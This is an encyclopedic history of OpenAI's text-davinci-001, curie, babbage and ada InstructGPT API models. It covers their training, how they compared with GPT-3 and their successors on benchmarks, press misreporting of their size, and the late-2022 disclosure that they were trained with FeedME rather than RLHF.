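# OpenAI's first InstructGPT API models: text-davinci-001, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001

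## From GPT-3 to a new default model, 2020 to January 2022

text-davinci-001, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001 were four language models that OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, offered from January 2022 to January 2024. Customers reached them through OpenAI's API, a paid service through which developers send text to a model and get text back. All four were versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with further training to make them carry out written instructions. On 27 January 2022 OpenAI, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), announced that models of this kind were now the default on the API, and called them InstructGPT.

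OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for three models in a research paper. The paper became well known for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model is trained to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly, so many people assumed that the four API models, or 001 models for short, were trained the same way. Late in 2022 OpenAI disclosed that it had instead trained at least three of them with a supervised method called FeedME. Much of what people wrote about the 001 models in the meantime was based on measurements of the paper's models.

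### What GPT-3 did with an instruction

GPT-3 dates from 28 May 2020, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*. It is a base model, meaning that it was trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, mostly from the internet. The user supplies a prompt, and the model returns a completion, which is text it predicts is likely to come next.

Such a model may continue a request instead of answering it. In its launch post, OpenAI gave the example of a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. An InstructGPT model gave a short answer about people going to the moon and sending back pictures.

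GPT-3 responded as its training had prepared it to. On a web page, a line like that could easily be part of a list of similar lines, such as a teacher's worksheet. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were text from a random web page.

Users learned to work around this by writing prompts in which the answer they wanted was also the likely continuation. Someone who wanted baby names would start a numbered list, fill in two names and stop at "3." Someone who wanted tweets sorted by sentiment would paste in a few tweets with their labels and then one without. Prompts with worked examples like these are called few-shot prompts. They often worked, but customers needed skill to write them.

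OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes, called davinci, curie, babbage and ada. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. OpenAI had published no sizes for its API models when EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to infer them. EleutherAI ran the four models on standard tests and looked for the closest match among the scores in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which lists results by size. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, gave these matches:

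| API model | Estimated parameters | Score of the API model | Published GPT-3 score at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 175 billion | 78.1% | 78.9% |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| ada | 350 million | 43.4% | 43.6% |

EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive but not ironclad. The davinci figure is the most reliable, since Epoch AI also lists davinci as the 175-billion-parameter model. The other three are estimates, though fairly good ones. The next size up from ada's match scored 51.0%, so neighbouring sizes at that end of the range are unlikely to have been confused. The names of the 001 models suggest that each was the same size as its namesake.

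### The beta of January 2021

OpenAI put its first instruction-following model, davinci-instruct-beta, on the API in January 2021, and later listed a curie-instruct-beta. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gives the beta's history.

The researchers wanted examples of people giving instructions to a model, but customers seldom sent instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them so badly. So contractors, whom the researchers called labelers, wrote the prompts. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, some paired an instruction with several sample questions and answers, and others were based on uses that people had named when applying for access to the API. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material by supervised learning alone.

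Once the beta was available, customers supplied the instructions themselves. Whenever users switched to an InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, they saw a notice that OpenAI might train later models on their prompts. The researchers used only prompts from the Playground, not those from customers' live products. They capped each user's contribution at 200 prompts, filtered personal information out of the training set, and made sure that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

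These prompts differed greatly from the usual academic benchmarks. Labelers classed 45.6% of them as text generation and 11.2% as brainstorming, while question answering and classification together made up about 18%. More than 96% of the data was in English.

### How OpenAI trained the paper's models

The paper's InstructGPT models came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 labelers, hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, supplied the human judgments. OpenAI had screened them for their ability to recognise and handle sensitive material. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two labelers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

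In the first stage of training, labelers wrote good answers to the 12,725 prompts in the training set, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Labelers had also written 11,295 of the prompts, and the other 1,430 came from customers.

Next the researchers built a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the data went much further than the number of prompts suggests. The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, r(x, y). The gap between the scores of two answers, A and B, translates into a probability:

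P(a labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices labelers made. The researchers used one 6B reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, partly because training a 175B reward model could be unstable.

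The last step was the reinforcement learning proper. The SFT model received about 31,000 customer prompts and produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the model towards answers with higher scores. No human rated these answers. That makes the step cheap to repeat, but it also carries a risk, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for a person, and hard training against it can turn up text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore charged the model for drifting away from its starting point. What it had to maximise was

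r(x, y) − β · log( probability of y under the new model / probability of y under the SFT model )

with β set to 0.02. An answer that the SFT model would hardly ever have produced needed a correspondingly better score to be worth giving.

PPO alone made the models worse at several academic tests, so for the final models the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into this step. They called the result PPO-ptx, and in the paper "InstructGPT" means this variant unless otherwise noted. The 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing to train and the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

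### What the paper's models could do

For the main test, labelers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had played no part in training. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. Against GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix that put it in the mood for instructions, the figure was 71 ± 4%. (Two of the researchers had spent an hour each hunting for the best prefix, so this was a serious attempt to help GPT-3.)

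The most widely repeated result was that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. The plot compares the two models indirectly, by how often each beat the 175B SFT model. The 1.3B InstructGPT model did so more often than the 175B GPT-3.

The test prompts came from people using an InstructGPT beta, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. The judges had also produced training data for the models, but a separate group of labelers who had produced none favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups were contractors from the same two firms, judging requests that other people had written, so the tests did not directly measure what the customers themselves would have preferred.

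For the 001 models, it matters how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitating demonstrations. In the preference tests, labelers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with the prefix, the SFT model and, highest, the PPO models. Imitation alone therefore improved on a well-prompted GPT-3, and reinforcement learning brought a further clear gain, with InstructGPT beating the 175B SFT model in 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons.

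On truthfulness and toxicity the SFT model's record is more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model into repeating common falsehoods, and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead to abusive text. Their automatic scores for the 175B models were:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers (higher is better) | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
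| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (higher is better) | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity, no instruction (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be biased and offensive (lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The TruthfulQA rows use a question-and-answer prompt with six worked examples. The SFT model gave true answers far more often than GPT-3, but about half of those were uninformative, so its share of answers that were both true and informative hardly improved. InstructGPT did much better on both measures, but its lead may be overstated. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring overstated the gains of the PPO models. They describe the improvement in human ratings as small but significant. The 1.3B InstructGPT model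 did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be offensive InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, as one might expect of a model that follows instructions better. Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic but also liked its output least, and the researchers suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate text. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

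The SFT model looks best when judged by how rarely it invents facts. The researchers took tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied, and had labelers mark answers that added something. Ouyang and colleagues give a rate of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's launch post has slightly different numbers and includes the SFT models: 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for SFT. OpenAI did not explain the gap between 21% and 17.2%. By the post's figures, adding reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate of invention compared with imitation alone. Length may be part of the reason, since the demonstrations that labelers wrote for their own prompts averaged 38 tokens (a token is often a word or part of one), and a model that writes less has less room to make things up.

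The training also made the models worse at some standard tests, which the researchers called an alignment tax. On SQuADv2, a test of answering questions about a passage, the 175B GPT-3 scored 64.3 without examples. PPO alone lowered this to 43.7, and mixing in the original training text raised it to 59.9. The final model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on SQuADv2, on translation from French and on DROP, which tests reasoning over paragraphs. The 175B InstructGPT model could also accept a false premise, and it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

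### The launch of 27 January 2022

Instruction-following models had been in beta on the API for about a year when OpenAI made them the default at launch. Customers could still choose the original GPT-3 models, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that day (Kahn (2022), *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). Leike told Kahn that reviewers and beta customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses. OpenAI gave customers a similar reason, "overwhelmingly positive feedback", in a notice that appears in Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*.

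Prices ran from $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, depending on speed and capability, according to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The lowest price was presumably for text-ada-001, the smallest model, and the highest, 75 times as much, for text-davinci-001, the largest.

In the launch post, OpenAI claimed that the InstructGPT models followed instructions much better than GPT-3, made up facts less often and were slightly less toxic. It said the release was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. It also described the training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. Its reason was that the extra training used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training.

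OpenAI also wrote that it had not had to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests. In the paper, however, the final model still trailed GPT-3 on several of those tests, and Leike acknowledged to Kahn that InstructGPT did not do quite as well on some benchmarks.

OpenAI called the models "far from fully aligned or fully safe" and acknowledged that they still produced toxic, biased and false text, and sometimes sexual or violent content that nobody had asked for. It said that following instructions better could also make the models easier to misuse, and that getting them to refuse harmful instructions reliably was still an open problem. In the meantime, OpenAI would keep reviewing customers' applications before they went live, filtering content and monitoring for misuse. It also cautioned that its labelers' preferences might not match those of any wider group, and that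 training on English instructions had biased the models towards the values of English-speaking people.

All the evidence in the post came from the research models. A customer reading the main text would have had little reason to think the API models were any different, since OpenAI described RLHF, reported the results and then announced that "these InstructGPT models" were the new default. OpenAI qualified that announcement in footnote B, writing that the API models were updated versions trained with the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a forthcoming publication.

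## How the models were received and what tests found, 2022 to 2023

Most coverage of the launch was favourable. Reporters followed the main text of OpenAI's post and did not mention footnote B. The technology site VentureBeat reported that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT before the switch. Customers had to opt in to the beta models at the time, so this suggests that many found them useful, though a few heavy users could have made a large share of the requests.

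Connor Leahy, a cofounder of EleutherAI who had no part in the research, told VentureBeat that the performance was impressive and called InstructGPT "one of the first applications of RLHF to an actual consumer-facing thing". He expected RLHF to become a standard method for many tasks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the site that the safer, more aligned models were also doing better in the market. Kahn was not surprised, since once a model is capable enough, most businesses want one they can trust, and suggested that academic benchmarks may be a poor guide to what businesses need.

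Many of the reservations were about faults that OpenAI had reported itself. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it struggled with instructions that set several conditions at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Axios called it overly deferential because it could offer several answers even when the context made one clearly right.

Several outlets were worried about misuse. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) called it the model's "dark side" and said a more powerful model could do more damage. Jan Leike told Kahn that someone could very easily teach the system to be more racist or sexist.

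VentureBeat also criticised OpenAI for not investigating how the labelers' biases might have entered the training and the tests. It cited research that found that people of different backgrounds disagreed about what counts as toxic, and that the average annotator was likely to mark phrases in African-American Vernacular English as toxic. A model trained on such judgments could learn to treat the dialect as offensive. OpenAI had trained reward models on some labelers' judgments and found that they predicted other labelers' preferences well. This makes it less likely that the models had fitted the tastes of a few individuals, but it would not reveal a bias that most labelers shared.

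Some coverage, such as Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI’s answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation*, presented InstructGPT mainly as a remedy for toxic language. However, OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its post that on customers' prompts InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 at avoiding sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups or encouragement of abuse, and that both models produced such text at equally low rates.

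### The mistake about size

Kahn wrote in *Fortune* that InstructGPT had about 1.5 billion variables, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Tech Brew called it 100 times smaller than GPT-3. The Decoder reported that the new default model had 1.3 billion parameters, as did Corrigan in PC Gamer, in *Human reinforced learning could mean 'more truthful and less toxic' AI*.

The figure almost certainly comes from the paper's best-known result, in which its 1.3B model beat the 175B GPT-3. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI built text-davinci-001, the largest API model, on the 175-billion-parameter davinci. Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's parameters but normally not their number. The API model closest in size to the paper's 1.3B model was probably text-babbage-001.

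*A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, one of the articles that made the mistake, gave InstructGPT 1.3 billion parameters but also printed a 75-fold range of prices, which would make little sense for a single small model.

The error misled readers about the choice customers faced. A customer moving from davinci to text-davinci-001 kept a model of the same size, but Kahn wrote that customers could still opt for "the larger GPT-3", as if they had to choose between good behaviour and size.

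The press also described the new default models as products of RLHF. VentureBeat and InfoQ described the paper's training stages, and Tech Brew reported that well-rated responses were used to train InstructGPT through a reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI's post had given that impression, but the company's later disclosure contradicted it for at least three of the four models.

### Developers' experience

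OpenAI recommended that developers switch to InstructGPT, Tech Brew reported. OpenAI also changed the sample code in its library for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. The sample request used davinci in version 2.0.1 and text-davinci-001 in version 2.0.2, according to a comparison on Socket, a site that tracks software packages.

Some developers preferred the old models. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user started a thread called *The new "instruct" Davinci text models are boring and repetitive*, complaining that the new models followed instructions but gave short and less creative answers. Another missed getting a completely different text each time they pressed the regenerate button, since the new models gave nearly the same one. A third asked for a phone recommendation and got the reply that no single phone was best.

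Others in the thread saw a use for both kinds of model. One user found the instruct models cheaper, more consistent and better suited to "lazier" prompts, and ran a poetry generator on text-davinci-002. That user still used the 2021 beta, davinci-instruct-beta, for creative work, and did not mind the new direction as long as OpenAI kept the older versions.

These views come from a handful of people who wrote after text-davinci-002 had come out. None named text-davinci-001, so their complaints are about the instruct davinci models in general. The complaints do fit the way OpenAI trained such models. A base model can continue a prompt in many ways, and training on chosen answers tends to concentrate the probability on a few of them. This helps customers who want the same format every time but may not suit a novelist who wants variety. Labelers' short demonstrations may also have encouraged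 short answers.

### text-davinci-002 takes over

OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in March 2022, so text-davinci-001 was its top instruction-following model for only about two months. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the new model could handle about 4,000 tokens at a time, compared with 2,048 for the smaller 001 models.

The three smaller models stayed current for much longer than text-davinci-001. *GPT-3 models* (Chris, 2023), a question posted on Microsoft's help forum on 31 January 2023, listed the current models as text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003, by then the newest davinci model. The small models were cheap. Liang and colleagues report costs that work out to about $0.0004 per thousand tokens for text-ada-001, half the lowest price at launch, and $0.02 for text-davinci-002.

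Researchers also called the new models InstructGPT. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) describes text-davinci-002 as a "large-scale InstructGPT model" and reports that adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer raised its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI also used the name for its API models, so the label was not wrong in itself, but readers could easily assume that the model had been through the training described in the InstructGPT paper.

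*Self-Instruct* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on instructions the model had generated itself and compared the result with "InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022)", its label for the API models text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. On one benchmark, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions, it used only text-davinci-001 of the three, because OpenAI had trained the newer models on more recent user data, which probably included the test questions.

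Readers also assumed that text-davinci-002 was the paper's InstructGPT. In a later online discussion, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one commenter wrote that this had been an easy assumption to make, and another replied that many people had made it, "including myself".

### The smaller models in Stanford's tests

Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested 30 language models under the same conditions in a project called HELM. The models included text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001, but the only large instruct model was text-davinci-002. In most tests, the prompt contained five worked examples.

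"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" ranked models by how often each was more accurate than another model across 16 core tests. text-davinci-002 came first, winning more than 90% of its comparisons. Only ten models won at least 55%, and all ten had more than 50 billion parameters. They included the original davinci, which had no instruction training. The three smaller 001 models won less than 55% and ranked below davinci, which was at least 26 times their estimated size.

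This is nearly the reverse of the 1.3B result that the press had repeated, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's labelers judged how well an answer met a customer's request, which base models tend to do badly. HELM gave the base model worked examples to follow, and most of its accuracy scores depended on matching a known answer. Liang and colleagues also expected their prompts to work poorly with small models.

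Their remarks on individual tests put a ceiling on how well the smaller 001 models can have done:

| Test | text-davinci-002 | Smaller 001 models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 35.0% | 16% at most |
| Synthetic reasoning in ordinary language | 65.1% | 29.4% at most |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 62.0% | 36.2% at most |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | 89.5% | 40% at most |

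The TruthfulQA row is not comparable with the scores in OpenAI's paper, because HELM allowed only five tokens per answer and scored accuracy alone.

The smaller models were more consistent, though. Liang and colleagues ran each test three times with different worked examples and measured the gap between a model's best and worst scores. The median gap was below 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 24 of 28 models (presumably all the models except the two code models). The four exceptions included the base models davinci, curie and ada. On one question-answering test, davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636, depending only on the examples. text-curie-001 and text-ada-001 were steadier than curie and ada, which suggests that instruction training made the choice of examples matter less.

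### text-davinci-001 compared with its successors

Ye and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran the most detailed independent test of text-davinci-001. They compared it with davinci and four later OpenAI models on nine language tasks, using 21 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the three prompts that worked best. They also made small changes to the test questions to see how easily these caused the models to make mistakes.

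text-davinci-001 was the weakest model after davinci on most tasks. It did worst at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. On CoNLL 2003, a standard dataset of news stories for this task, it scored 18.9 out of 100 without worked examples, compared with 54.7 for text-davinci-002 and 50.5 for text-davinci-003. Three examples raised its score to 35.7, still far behind the other two.

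The text-davinci-001 model was about average at reading comprehension and at judging whether a film review was positive. Without examples, it scored 73.4 on the reading test SQuAD 1.1, ahead of text-davinci-003 at 66.8 and the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo at 55.3. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a full sentence loses marks even when it is right. Ye and colleagues gave this as the reason for gpt-3.5-turbo's low score, and it may also have lowered text-davinci-003's. With three examples showing the expected format, text-davinci-003 rose to 89.6 and text-davinci-001 to 85.4.

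Ye and colleagues suggested that a model does better on the kinds of tasks in its fine-tuning data. They could not check this because OpenAI had not published which tasks it used.

Their laptop-review test illustrates how little some of the differences mean. The model has to classify whether a review's writer liked a particular feature, such as the screen. In the last column, the reviews have been altered to reverse that opinion.

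| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples | Opinion reversed, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 85.2% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 53.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.4% | 86.1% | 85.4% | 56.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.8% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 47.0% |

All three models were tested on the full set of 331 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-002 led text-davinci-001 by 1.2 percentage points, or about four reviews. text-davinci-001's score varied by 1.7 points either way, presumably between the three prompts, so the models in the first column could easily have ranked differently. All three scored much lower on the reversed reviews, and the newest model scored lowest.

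These results do not show the effect of the training method alone, because OpenAI also changed the base model. It built text-davinci-001 on davinci, but text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a later model trained on ordinary text and code. It then developed text-davinci-002 further into text-davinci-003. Ye and colleagues list the same training method, FeedME, for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, so the gap between those two is more likely to come from the different base models or newer training data. On the CoNLL names test, code-davinci-002 scored 69.0 without examples, higher than both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Much of text-davinci-002's lead over text-davinci-001 on that test may therefore come from its base model.

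Comparing text-davinci-001 with davinci avoids that problem, but Ye and colleagues ran davinci on only 100 questions per dataset, and text-davinci-001 on up to 1,000. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 questions and 2.5 with 1,000. The results for davinci also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers removed the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt, davinci gave far fewer usable answers on most of the datasets they tried, and none on some. It could therefore have scored low on questions it was able to answer, because it had not treated the prompt as a question.

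## The disclosure that the models were not trained with RLHF, late 2022

The mistake about RLHF came to light because of odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, the successor to text-davinci-001. A researcher writing as janus described this behaviour on 8 November 2022 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, based on work done at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

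Mode collapse, as janus used the term, meant a drastic bias towards particular completions. When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it almost always generated a reply that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The base model davinci was much less predictable. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

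*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, hardly changed the answers at 1.4 and soon made them incoherent at 1.9. This was evidence against the obvious explanation, that training had made the model more confident across the board, because a higher temperature can counteract that. janus also altered the answer about bugs halfway through and let the model continue. The continuation usually returned to the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real.

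RLHF seemed a likely cause because it trains a model to maximise a score, which doesn't require spreading probability over several answers if one of them scores best. A model trained to predict text does best by spreading its probability over everything that might plausibly come next.

Later that month janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and the correction extended this to text-davinci-001. janus had only just discovered footnote B in OpenAI's launch post, which mentioned a slightly different training method. A Conjecture post from 23 November links to the correction, so it probably appeared within about two weeks of the original.

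janus had spent months telling dozens of people about strange behaviour "due to RLHF", and none of them had objected. The observations still stood, janus wrote, but readers should replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" throughout.

### The model index

OpenAI named the method on a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". The company later took the page down, but several papers quote it.

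The index more likely appeared at the end of November 2022 than in October, the date given by a participant in a 2025 forum discussion. A commenter on janus's correction wrote that OpenAI had "just released" the index, and gave its entry for text-davinci-003. OpenAI announced that model on 28 November, according to VentureBeat (2022). Two days later, VentureBeat quoted Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which refers readers to the index. An earlier version could have gone online in October, but if so, janus and many attentive readers missed it.

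The index gave these methods for the instruction-following models:

| API model | Training method |
|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO with a reward model |
| text-ada-001 | No method given |

OpenAI may well have trained text-ada-001 the same way as the other three models, but the index did not confirm this. It also did not match any of the paper's RLHF models to a model on the API. The closest was text-davinci-003, which Jan Leike called largely equivalent but not identical to the InstructGPT models, according to The Decoder. Customers therefore waited ten months after the InstructGPT launch for a model trained the way the launch post had described.

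### How FeedME works

FeedME is short for "feedback made easy". Ye and colleagues repeat OpenAI's definition of it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

The demonstrations work as they do in ordinary SFT. For the rest of the data, existing models answer prompts and labelers rate the answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI keeps the answers that score 7, adds them to the demonstrations and trains a model to imitate the whole collection. OpenAI published no formula, but the standard loss for this kind of training is

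L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(y | x) over the kept prompts x and answers y

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x. Training lowers the loss by making the kept answers more likely.

For the paper's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the reward minus the drift penalty, plus a term for the original training text they mixed in:

J(θ) = average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of log π_θ(z)

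In the last term, z is a passage of that text and γ is the weight on predicting it well. The first average is over answers the model writes during training, so the answers change as the model changes. FeedME uses answers that exist before training starts.

Suppose labelers rate ten answers to one prompt. Two get a 7, three get a 6, four get middling scores and one gets a 1. FeedME trains the model on the two 7s and discards the other eight, so it treats a 6 the same as the 1. A reward model trained on a ranking of similar answers would learn that the 6 is much better than the 1, and PPO could use that difference. PPO can also directly lower the probability of a bad answer, while FeedME lowers it only by making other answers more likely.

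The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the filter shifts the probability distribution of answers. It is the average difference between each answer's log probability under the new distribution and under the old one, taken over answers sampled from the new distribution. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a model's own answers pass the filter with probability p. Removing the failures multiplies the probability of every passing answer by 1/p, so that the total is still 1. The log probability of each passing answer therefore rises by ln(1/p), which is also the average increase. In the example, p is 0.2, which gives 1.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If only one answer in ten passes, the figure is 2.3 nats. It is lower if labelers sometimes pass an answer that they would fail on another day.

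One round of filtering can therefore move the target only a limited distance, but PPO can go much further. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best possible result under a reward and a drift penalty is each answer's starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. With the InstructGPT paper's β of 0.02, and ignoring the γ term, a one-point lead in reward would multiply an answer's relative odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Real training stops far short of that, but the penalty alone would not have kept the model's answers varied.

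These figures describe the targets, which a trained model may not match. A model that sees the same few answers many times may become more confident in them than the filtered data warrants. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data because people preferred the results, even though the models began to overfit after one pass. It is unknown how many passes OpenAI used for FeedME.

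### Whose answers the models imitated

The calculation above also assumes that a model imitates its own answers, but OpenAI seems to have used answers from several models. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Leike said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", probably with very few from base models.

He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If RLHF models were among them, text-davinci-001 could have learned some of their behavior through FeedME without being trained with reinforcement learning itself. This is quite plausible, because according to footnote B the API models used the same human feedback data as the research models, and Ouyang and colleagues report that some of the answers in their comparison data came from PPO models, though most came from supervised ones.

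### Is it reinforcement learning anyway?

Some readers of the index argued that FeedME was a form of reinforcement learning, because people reward a model's good answers and training makes such answers more likely. If the process repeats, it steers the model towards high reward, as reinforcement learning is meant to.

The mathematics partly supports this view. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. If answers rated 7 get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, REINFORCE trains the model to imitate only the answers rated 7. For the first training step, on answers the model has just written, this is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the answers rated 7.

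Their opponents replied that reinforcement learning can do things that imitation cannot. Suppose a system's training data contains one route that went from A through B and ended badly, and another that started at B and ended well. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can combine the two into a route that goes from A to B and then to the good ending. A system that imitates only the best routes in its data will not find this route, because the data does not contain it in full.

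This difference is real but matters less for the InstructGPT models than for a robot or a game player. PPO training gave the InstructGPT models a single score for each answer to a prompt, so there were no separate routes to combine, at least at the level of whole answers.

A better reason to call FeedME supervised learning is that it is equivalent to REINFORCE only while a model learns from its own fresh answers, and by Leike's account the answers came from earlier models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) also treats FeedME models and RLHF models as separate groups. Even if FeedME counts as reinforcement learning under the broadest definition, the method as OpenAI described it does not include the PPO stage that made the InstructGPT paper famous.

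### How much difference the method made

The best test would compare text-davinci-001 with a PPO model built on the same base, but the index listed no such model. The next best comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, since OpenAI developed the second from the first and added PPO.

People preferred summaries by the PPO model, text-davinci-003, to those by text-davinci-002. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) had models summarise 100 news articles in specific ways, such as a timeline of one company's decisions. Annotators ranked the summaries, and the researchers converted the ranks to a score out of 5. text-davinci-003 scored 3.24 and text-davinci-002 scored 2.34. The share of summaries without factual errors was 71% for text-davinci-003 and 64% for text-davinci-002.

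Ye and colleagues found the two models comparable on most standard language tasks, though text-davinci-003 was worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. This fits Leike's remark, quoted by The Decoder, that text-davinci-003 scored higher with human raters "without being fundamentally more capable". OpenAI warned in the index that even models with the same training method might have been trained on different data, so PPO may not explain all the differences between the two.

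*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture, repeated some of janus's tests on text-davinci-003 and did not find the fixation on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently give the most varied answers. janus had also found that text-davinci-002 kept ending a comic story early by having the narrator leave. In the follow-up, the old base model davinci did this in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature, which makes any model more repetitive.

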